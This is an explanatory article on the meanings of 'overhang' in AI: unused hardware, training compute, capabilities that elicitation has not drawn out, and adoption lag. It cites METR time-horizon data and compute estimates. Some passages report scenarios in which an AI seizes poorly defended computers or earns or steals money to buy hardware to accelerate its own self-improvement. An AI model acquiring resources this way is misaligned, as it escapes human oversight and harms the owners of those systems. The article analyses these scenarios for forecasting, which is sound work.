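# What "capability overhang", "deployment overhang" and "diffusion lag" mean in AI

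## The steps from computer chips to economic effects

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), an "overhang" is a gap between one thing and another that has advanced further, where the difference goes unused. Writers use the term for different gaps. Some mean computer chips that nobody has yet used for AI. Others mean abilities of a finished AI system that its testers have not found, or abilities that anyone can buy but few people use. A related term from the study of how technologies spread, "diffusion lag", is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide adoption or measurable effect.

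Suppose an engineer and an economist agree that "there is a large overhang". The engineer is thinking of data centres whose chips could be switched to AI development at short notice, and expects a sudden rise in what AI can do. The economist is thinking of office workers who pay for a chatbot and use it to tidy up their emails. She expects years of gradual catching up, even if no company ever builds a better system. Their forecasts are nearly opposite, but both use the word correctly and they don't contradict each other, because they are describing gaps at different points between chips and the economy. Missing software keeps the engineer's gap open, while habits and workplaces keep the economist's open.

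*Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists 101 definitions for 69 terms coined for advanced AI. The word "overhang" is confusing because it has half a dozen meanings, so it helps to describe the steps from chips to economic effects before applying the word to any of them.

### Hardware, model, product, use

The sequence starts with the specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, that developers use to build and run AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says "compute" commonly means the hardware needed to develop and deploy AI systems, but that its meaning varies with context. The word often refers to an amount of calculation instead.

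Chips are used both to train AI models and to run them. An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Running the model, which specialists call inference, means using those numbers to produce outputs without changing them. The developer pays for training up front, but every question adds to the cost of running the model.

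Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. In an invented but realistic example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. With another 10,000 chips, the developer could finish the same training in 50 days, or spend the full 100 days and train on twice the compute. The extra chips could instead run more copies of an existing model. So even "idle chips" could mean either chips available for a bigger training run or chips available to run models that have already been trained.

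When training ends, nobody fully knows what the model can do. Testers have to draw out its abilities by wording requests well, supplying tools such as a file editor, and writing a "scaffold", a program that lets the model work through a task in many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this. METR tries a new model on a small practice set, picks a scaffold and repairs spurious failures. It then runs the model six times independently on each task in a larger set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may produce in each run. This takes at least one or two weeks. A tester with a worse scaffold might well find the same model less capable. "Capability" therefore means what a trained model can do with a stated amount of effort to draw it out.

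After that, the developer decides whether to release the model and with what restrictions. People then may or may not use the product. The effects, such as hours saved, goods produced and illnesses treated, come last. A gap can open at any of these steps.

| Term | What is ahead | What is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Computing hardware in existence | Hardware needed to run an AI system at the moment it is first built |
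| Training compute overhang | The biggest training run developers could quickly mount, if they wanted to and the law allowed it | The biggest they have mounted |
| Elicitation gap | What a model shows with better prompts, tools or light further training | What it shows in ordinary tests or use |
| Release gap | A developer's strongest internal model | The strongest model outsiders can use |
| Use gap | What available models can do | What people have them do |
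| Value gap | What available models can do | The benefit people, firms or countries get from them |

Writers' labels do not match these rows neatly. The AI company Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" to mean that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, while others use the phrase for the release gap or the use gap. In January 2026, OpenAI used "capability overhang" for the use gap in *Ending the Capability Overhang* and for the value gap in *AI for self empowerment*.

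The "takeoff" in the engineer's forecast is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. The usual mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that such automation could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Takeoff describes how fast AI changes, whereas an overhang is a state of affairs at one moment. A large overhang may or may not contribute to a fast takeoff, and better research methods could in principle drive a takeoff even if every chip were already in use.

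### Putting a number on capability

Measuring any of these gaps requires a way to measure what models can do. The usual way is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks soon stop being useful because models score near the maximum. It is also hard to compare a score of 70 percent on one benchmark with a score of 40 percent on another.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a common unit: the time a task takes a person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest asks which of four file names belongs to a shell script, and takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing share trades run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, 2,529 hours in all, to establish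 how long each one takes. The models then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, called its "50 percent time horizon". By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Horizons doubled roughly every seven months between the two models.

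A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required, so figures that omit the rate can mislead. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80 percent success than at 50 percent, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent has one of only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 percent. In January 2026 OpenAI, citing METR, put the best models at a little over 30 minutes. The longest horizon METR had measured by that month was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Most of that tenfold difference probably comes from the success rate used, since OpenAI was describing tasks that models complete "reliably" and Cotra was describing tasks they complete about half the time.

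A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon cannot necessarily do any two hours of an employee's work, because the human times come from people new to the task, who are closer to freelance contractors than to experienced staff. On a sample of METR's own programming work, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

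More recent measurements are higher and less certain. By March 2026, Cotra was reporting a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few very long tasks to tell strong models apart. METR extended its tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

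Benchmarks can make an overhang look bigger than it is, because a task that a firm doesn't give to a model isn't part of the overhang if the model would have failed at it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at 80 percent success, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times those on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

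### The size of a gap and the length of a delay

Suppose the measurement problem is solved. Let C(t) be capability at time t, for example the length in hours of the longest task that available models can do at some fixed success rate. Let U(t) be use, the length in hours of the longest task that people actually give them. The two curves must use the same unit to be comparable.

The gap between capability and use at time t is C(t) − U(t), an amount of capability. The lag is the amount of time since capability was at the current level of use. If capability was at that level at time s, so that C(s) = U(t), the lag is t − s.

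The two behave differently. In an invented example, capability starts at 1 hour and doubles every 6 months, and use follows the same path 12 months later.

| Month | Capability (hours) | Use (hours) | Gap (hours) | Ratio | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 18 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Between month 12 and month 24, the gap grew from 3 hours to 12, while the ratio of capability to use stayed at 4 and the lag stayed at 12 months. The claims that the overhang is widening and that adoption is no further behind than it was a year ago are therefore both correct, because they use different measures.

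The gap widens entirely because capability grows exponentially. With a steady 12-month lag, use is always a quarter of capability, so the gap is always three quarters of capability and doubles whenever capability doubles. To hold the gap at 3 hours, users would have had to reach 13-hour tasks by month 24, less than two months after capability did, so the lag would have had to fall from 12 months to under two. The gap can also shrink without anyone adopting faster. If capability stopped growing at 16 hours in month 24 and use kept to its old path, the gap would fall to 8 hours by month 30, even though people would still be doing what had been possible a year earlier. Whether the gap widens or narrows is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people are adopting AI.

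Another reason to keep the gap and the lag separate is that whether the gap widens can depend on the unit used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the size of an AI advance need a scale on which each added unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Hours of human work do not seem to have it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the example is rewritten in doublings instead of hours, capability goes from 2 to 4, use goes from 0 to 2, and the gap stays at 2 instead of widening. The lag is still 12 months, because it depends only on when the capability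 curve passed a given level and not on how far apart the levels are.

The lag has its own weakness, because it can be wrong if capability and use aren't measured on the same scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. If the same error affects both capability and use, the lag stays the same. But the figures for use may well come from a different source, such as a survey of employees, and then the error affects only capability. In the example, a factor of 2.3 equals about seven months of progress, so a true lag of 12 months could be measured as anything from 5 to 19 months.

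A gap's closing time is how long it would take to close once its barrier was gone, and neither number measures this. A use gap with a 12-month lag might close within weeks if the only barrier was a legal ban that a court then struck down. A gap with the same lag could stay open for years if firms first had to retrain their staff and reorganise their work.

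## Overhang as unused computing hardware

In its oldest use in AI, "overhang" describes a situation in which the chips to run a program that thinks well exist, but nobody knows how to write one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used this idea in December 2008 to explain why he expected a fast takeoff. He named several unused resources, including some that were not hardware.

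One was a sudden gain of computing power, which he called a resource bonanza. He imagined an AI that runs on 1,000 processors and improves itself so slowly that its next set of changes would take fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold, which would still cut fifty years to five. Each improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would do more to speed up the next one. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction starts. He thought a sufficiently bad program, however, would gain little even from a computer the size of the Moon.

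The AI in this example would need ten million processors, far more than criminals had managed to hijack. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cite estimates of between a few thousand and 350,000 machines for the largest networks of compromised computers. Renting looks more realistic. They point out that an AI with some money could spend all of it on a short rental and get a much larger temporary boost than its budget would suggest.

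Yudkowsky saw a subtler hardware overhang in the speed of ordinary chips. A processor in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. A brain that recognises a face within a second must therefore do it in about 100 consecutive steps, using vast numbers of neurons in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel machinery only makes up for the neurons' slowness. If so, a mid-sized cluster of computers with the right program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. He also briefly mentioned people's failure to use existing experimental data efficiently, a problem that a better thinker might fix but more chips would not.

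### Late software and a sharp takeoff

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the software arriving later than the hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined that assumption in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a common forecast that hardware more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within several decades, that human-level software would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software, because people can have a fast enough computer without knowing how to program human-level AI.

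In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg partly agreed with the critics. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not improved to match. He thought this was because AI needs insights that come one after another, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

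If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it, which is probably one of the largest in the world. They have no spare computers for more copies, so at first AI can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they succeed, they have far more computing power than one human-level AI needs, and can immediately run many copies or a few very fast ones. AI arrives later in this case, and the takeoff is much sharper. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

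If AI disappointed for many years, that would suggest that software is the bottleneck and an overhang is building up, but most people would conclude that there is nothing to prepare for. Sandberg raised the idea of deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, but doubted that anyone would want to.

The sharpness of the transition also depends on how suddenly the software improves. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast a single upgrade that takes an AI from the level of a chimpanzee to roughly that of a human with a long series of upgrades that each add 1 percent. If the upgrades were small, companies would find uses for the spare hardware along the way, and the transition would be more gradual however many chips were available at the start.

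### What counts as a hardware overhang

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang", in which cheap computing power is so plentiful by the time researchers work out the software for human-level AI that copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called much the same situation a "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He added a "content overhang", the store of human writing and data that an AI could absorb once it was able to understand it. An AI at human level might read the whole internet quickly and become much more capable as a result.

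*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, summarises his model as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by adding effort. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because a project can enlarge its system by orders of magnitude if suitable chips are for sale, and buying chips is usually easier than having a new idea.

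*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI Impacts research group, which studies the future of AI, gives the most precise definition. It describes a situation in which, by the time developers finish the software for powerful AI systems, enough hardware to run many of them already exists and its owners could divert it to AI. This includes hardware that is busy with other work, such as weather forecasts or video games. Once one such system existed, many more would probably soon follow. In the opposite case, developers finish the software while the hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI costs a great deal to run and stays rare.

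*Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, instead defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. On this definition, a more efficient algorithm can suddenly create an overhang even if every chip in the world is already running AI.

It is very hard to tell how large a hardware overhang is before the software exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare two estimates of the brain's computing capacity, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, with the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, which reached about 10¹⁶. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the supercomputer could have run 100 human-level AIs by the lower estimate, but had only a tenth of the capacity needed for one by the higher. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the units for brains and supercomputers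 aren't directly comparable, so even this thousandfold range understates the uncertainty.

### How many copies one cluster can run

Training one of today's models takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so researchers with barely enough hardware to train a model can then run many copies. There can therefore be a large hardware overhang even if hardware was the bottleneck all along. Sandberg's case for a soft takeoff assumes that these researchers would have no computers left for extra copies, which is wrong for today's models.

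Two standard approximations give a sense of the size. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D the number of tokens in its training data. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, since each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about twice as much again as producing the output. So:

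operations used in training = 6 × N × D

tokens the same hardware can produce in the same time = (6 × N × D) / (2 × N) = 3 × D

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same chips can produce about 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, whatever the model's size. That is 5.8 million tokens a second, or roughly 580,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens a second each. Running around the clock, the copies would work as many hours as about 2.4 million people with 40-hour weeks.

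*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates 1.2 million copies by a different method. Its pseudonymous author took the 24,000 chips in the cluster on which Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, assumed that each chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second, and divided the total by 40 tokens a second per copy. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the estimate would be 4.8 million, about eight times the figure above. Most of the difference arises because the model is small relative to the cluster. By the 3 × D rule, chips that can produce 48 million tokens a second could have trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in about 11 days instead of 90. Meta was also training a much larger model at the time.

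The number of copies of a model that can run on its training hardware tends to grow as models get bigger. A reader of AI Impacts' blog explained that tripling a model's size means training takes about nine times as much computation, because developers also use about three times as much data, while running the model takes only three times as much. The same reader guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight.

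Chips run a model less efficiently than they train it, and none of these figures account for the difference. In training, the text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, and for every new token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, which is slow compared with the arithmetic. Operators compensate by running many copies together, so that each fetch serves all of them. But each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on, so the memory soon fills up.

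Readers of devrandom's post disagreed about how much this matters. One estimated from AI companies' prices that writing is only 3 to 10 times less efficient than reading. Another replied that these prices are averages that include customers with short questions, which need hardly any working memory. The second reader gave an example of a long task in which each copy takes up a tenth of a machine's memory. About ten copies then fit, but the chips need about 1,000 to keep their arithmetic units busy, so they run at 1 percent of capacity. If they run at 30 percent when reading, writing is 30 times less efficient.

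| Efficiency of running compared with training | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| The same | 580,000 |
| 3 times lower | 190,000 |
| 10 times lower | 58,000 |
| 30 times lower | 19,000 |

Long tasks also cost more because the model has to take in everything relevant before it writes anything. In the second reader's example from 2024, a programming request that filled GPT-4 Turbo's context (the most text it could take in at once) cost $1.25 for the input and $0.03 for the output. Counting only the tokens that a copy writes therefore leaves out most of the cost. Memory could be an even tighter limit for much larger models. The same reader estimated that a million copies of a model with 100 trillion parameters would need around ten million chips, even if each copy's own memory were only 1 percent of the total.

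So the calculation gives an upper limit that could easily be too high by a factor of ten or more. But even 19,000 tireless copies of a human-level researcher would be a large research organisation, so the mechanism would still matter at the lower figure.

According to devrandom, the copies would cooperate better than people because they are identical, so a developer can train one copy on something new and pass the result to all the others. Several readers replied that identical copies would also share blind spots, and that groups of people benefit from their differences. One argued that combining many copies of a model had so far produced only small gains in intelligence, and expected copies to behave like a human organisation, which gets through more work than its members could alone but isn't much smarter than they are. That seems the safer assumption. If it is right, an overhang of copies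 would mainly increase the amount of work AI can do, and 580,000 copies may still be unable to solve problems that are too hard for one.

### From running a finished AI to training a bigger one

The definitions so far mostly concern hardware for running an AI that already exists. This was a natural concern in 2008, when Yudkowsky was thinking of programs that mainly lacked a good design. As training runs came to need thousands of chips, the possible size of the next run became important, and people began to call that an "overhang" too. According to another comment on AI Impacts' blog, people have also used the word to mean that running models is cheap, though less often recently.

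Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found so many definitions that he advised people to avoid the term or define it every time. When he asked a handful of friends what "hardware overhang" meant, their answers varied, but the most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He objected that with arbitrarily good methods, developers could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the existence of enough hardware implies nothing. The relevant amount is how much hardware developers need with the methods they actually have. The AI Impacts definition avoids this problem because it refers to the moment when developers finish the software.

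Stein-Perlman suggests that if people must have a standard definition of overhang, it should be how much developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. This is the training compute overhang, and the world's total supply of chips affects it only indirectly.

The training compute overhang and the hardware overhang can move in opposite directions. A developer that puts every chip it can get into one training run has no training compute overhang left. When the run ends, the same chips can run copies of the new model, so the hardware overhang is as large as that developer could make it. The claim that "the overhang has been used up" could then be true of the training compute overhang but false of the hardware overhang.

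One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post proposed splitting the term at the arrival of human-level AI, which the commenter called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A "pre-AGI" overhang exists if developers could find a way to build AGI before their training runs reach the largest size they could manage at short notice. Present methods might already be enough, with less scaling than a Manhattan Project would involve, or developers might first need an insight that they have a realistic chance of finding. A "post-AGI" overhang is the room for improvement left in the first AGI's algorithms, measured as the gap in intelligence between that AGI and a better design trained with the same amount of compute. The commenter first described this as a gap in compute, then corrected it to a gap in intelligence after a reply asked what was being compared.

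The split is useful because it separates progress towards human-level AI from progress after it, which was the subject of Bostrom's original discussion. It may also explain what Sam Altman of OpenAI meant in 2023 when he linked an earlier arrival of AGI to a smaller compute overhang. But the post-AGI version has little to do with the amount of hardware. It depends entirely on how far the first AGI's design falls short of the best one, so it could be enormous even in a world with only one data centre.

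The size of the training compute overhang depends on how long a period counts as "quickly". A developer that could double its largest run in a month might need years to enlarge it a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the cost of the hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold increase would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, about $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether the resulting model would be worth it, so investors expand in steps. Any forecast of what would follow a pause in training has to specify the period allowed for expansion.

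### Whether the gains can happen only once

Spare hardware can be put to use only once, and any further expansion requires more chips. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion thought this weakened Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, because the hardware and content overhangs were "one-off events" that developers seemed likely to have used up already. Another comment raised the question of why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will have bought a lot of it long before AI reaches that level.

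A third participant considered two ways around the objection. The first was that a system below human level might not be able to use the resources at all, for example because it can't read. In that case, the sudden change comes from learning to read, which is what needs explaining. The second was that a human-level AI might earn or steal money to buy hardware that its creators couldn't afford. That would help a small group working in a basement much more than a project with a government's budget.

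The objection has held up well for content. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet from the beginning, so it will not be new material for a human-level AI. For hardware, there was unused capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could switch to designs better suited to AI. By the newsletter's count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Its author expects the effect to fade over the next few years, as AI takes up most of the advanced manufacturing capacity that factories could switch to it.

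This was mostly an overhang of factories that could make AI chips, not of finished chips waiting for software. It closed over several years, with a large rise in AI investment. Factories take time to switch, and the models that used the chips improved step by step. This fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's point about gradual upgrades better than it fits Sandberg's late and sudden breakthrough.

The objection is weaker against the argument about running many copies. When a developer finishes training a more capable model, the cluster it used could run a great many copies of that model the same day. If the model has an ability that nobody had before, anyone with its parameters and enough chips can then use that ability on a large scale. This recurs with each new model, as long as training takes far more computing power than running a copy. Whether a developer can exploit the overhang depends on what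 else it needs the chips for.

### Idle chips and busy chips

Very few AI chips seem to have been idle in 2026. Nvidia's H100, introduced four years earlier, had been getting cheaper to rent as newer models replaced it. The newsletter Second Thoughts reports that its rental price then began to soar because customers wanted every chip available, old or new. Idle chips would have pushed rents down. Memory chips are also scarce, and one analyst cited by the newsletter expected AI to use most of the world's production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla find that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

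Data centres have some unused computing capacity. Epoch AI points out that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do, because researchers wait between runs, jobs fail and code needs debugging. But this idle time comes in small pieces, and a developer can't easily combine it for one large training run. Chips that are in use may also be able to do more work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. To the extent that this gain came from better software, the chips already in use had an overhang of the kind that LessWrong's entry describes.

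Scarcity doesn't rule out a hardware overhang as AI Impacts defines it, since busy hardware can still be diverted, but diverting it means giving up the work it was doing. According to figures Epoch AI took from press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for training and research, and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers. If it could have moved all its hardware freely, cutting off every customer would have increased its computing for research by only about two thirds. Stopping all research would have let it run only about two and a half times as many copies of its models. Anthropic's spending has since grown much larger, reaching nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

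A developer has more room if it only wants to enlarge its biggest training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at all three companies it studied, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the share were a fifth (an invented figure), a company that suspended its other research could in principle make the final run five times as large, but it would lose the experiments it uses to design the run.

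Some hardware would be unavailable to an AI developer even in an emergency. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to customers from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Much of the remaining hardware belongs to other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year. A company that began with a tenth of the world's AI computing would need about four years to reach just under a third, unless it persuaded or forced other owners to hand over their chips sooner.

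## Overhang as ability that a trained model has not shown

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the model had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it (quoted in Willison, 2023). Clark meant that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying GPT-4 knew how much the finished model could do, and that everyone would find out together over the next few years. This overhang consists of abilities that ordinary tests and use don't bring out (an elicitation gap), not of spare chips.

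Clark worried that people can't know every way to misuse a model without knowing everything it can do. Developers choose safeguards based on their tests. If testers miss a model's ability to break into banking software, for example, the developer has no reason to guard against it, and a customer may discover it after release. In its safety documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI similarly advised planning for sudden jumps in a model's abilities after release, because better prompts or further training can improve the same model.

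People still use the term in Clark's sense. In *Building the Future of AI*, a talk on OpenAI's forum, Varshney (2026) blamed the overhang on people's habit of thinking about a new technology in terms of an old one. When people thought of radio as a wireless telegraph, they expected it to carry messages from one point to another, but its main use turned out to be broadcasting.

### Hidden at what budget

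*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions of exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

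On this definition it is very hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might reveal it. A language model also gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking it "can" produce the answer to nearly any question. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider only what a model can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. They call this its "accessible support".

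The simplest budget is a number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, known as pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds at a task on 1 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure, while a tester who tries the same model 256 times has a 92 percent chance of seeing a success. A claim that an ability is hidden is therefore incomplete unless it gives both a number of attempts at which the ability doesn't appear and a larger number at which it does. It also matters whether anyone can pick out a good answer from the 256, which is easy for a password and hard for a business plan.

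### From rewording a request to retraining the model

The easiest way to draw out ability is to change the prompt. A user can include a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step before answering, which is called chain of thought. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on one set of school maths problems, chain of thought helped a Google model with 62 billion parameters more than enlarging it to 540 billion did. Chain of thought requires no further training, but the model writes up to ten times as much text.

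Testers can also let the model work for longer or make many attempts. Davidson and colleagues describe a method in which a model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model, trained to spot errors, picks the best. This makes each answer about 200 times as expensive.

Building tools and scaffolds also takes engineers' time. A calculator makes up for poor arithmetic, and a scaffold can store notes, run code and send the model back to fix its mistakes. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models whose time horizons they measured, and less on the others. For this reason, they treat the horizons as lower bounds in an appendix to their paper.

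The last method is fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on examples of the task. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically took less than 1 percent of the computing used in the model's original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, or a developer willing to do the training, but it can use the least computing of any method over time because it often adds none to each answer.

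### Measuring the gain in training compute

To compare gains across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score with the improvement, such as a better prompt. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The gain is:

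compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique was worth as much, on that test, as training with five times the compute.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The original model took 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. With its tools, it beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times, though the fine-tuning used only about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its compute. It barely improved at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

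| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 |
| Toolformer | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 |
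| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training to follow instructions | None to over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques the researchers surveyed had a gain above 5. They took their data from other people's papers and ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The Toolformer figure could be too low, because Toolformer beat GPT-3 instead of matching it. But the definition assumes that developers trained the comparison model efficiently, and later research showed that GPT-3 had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. A better-designed model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, which would make the gain smaller.

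The measure also works poorly at the extremes. The gain of 3,900 for following instructions probably reflects how little extra training on raw text helps with following instructions, more than the size of the hidden ability. And if a model can't do a task at all without a scaffold, such as running a chemistry experiment, there is no baseline score to compare against. A gain of 20 on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

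The low cost of improving a model may matter more for safety than the exact gain, because many people can afford to improve a leading model that only a few companies could afford to train. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protective measures before its tests show a dangerous level of ability, to allow for improvements that others will find later.

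### Larger budgets and better scaffolds

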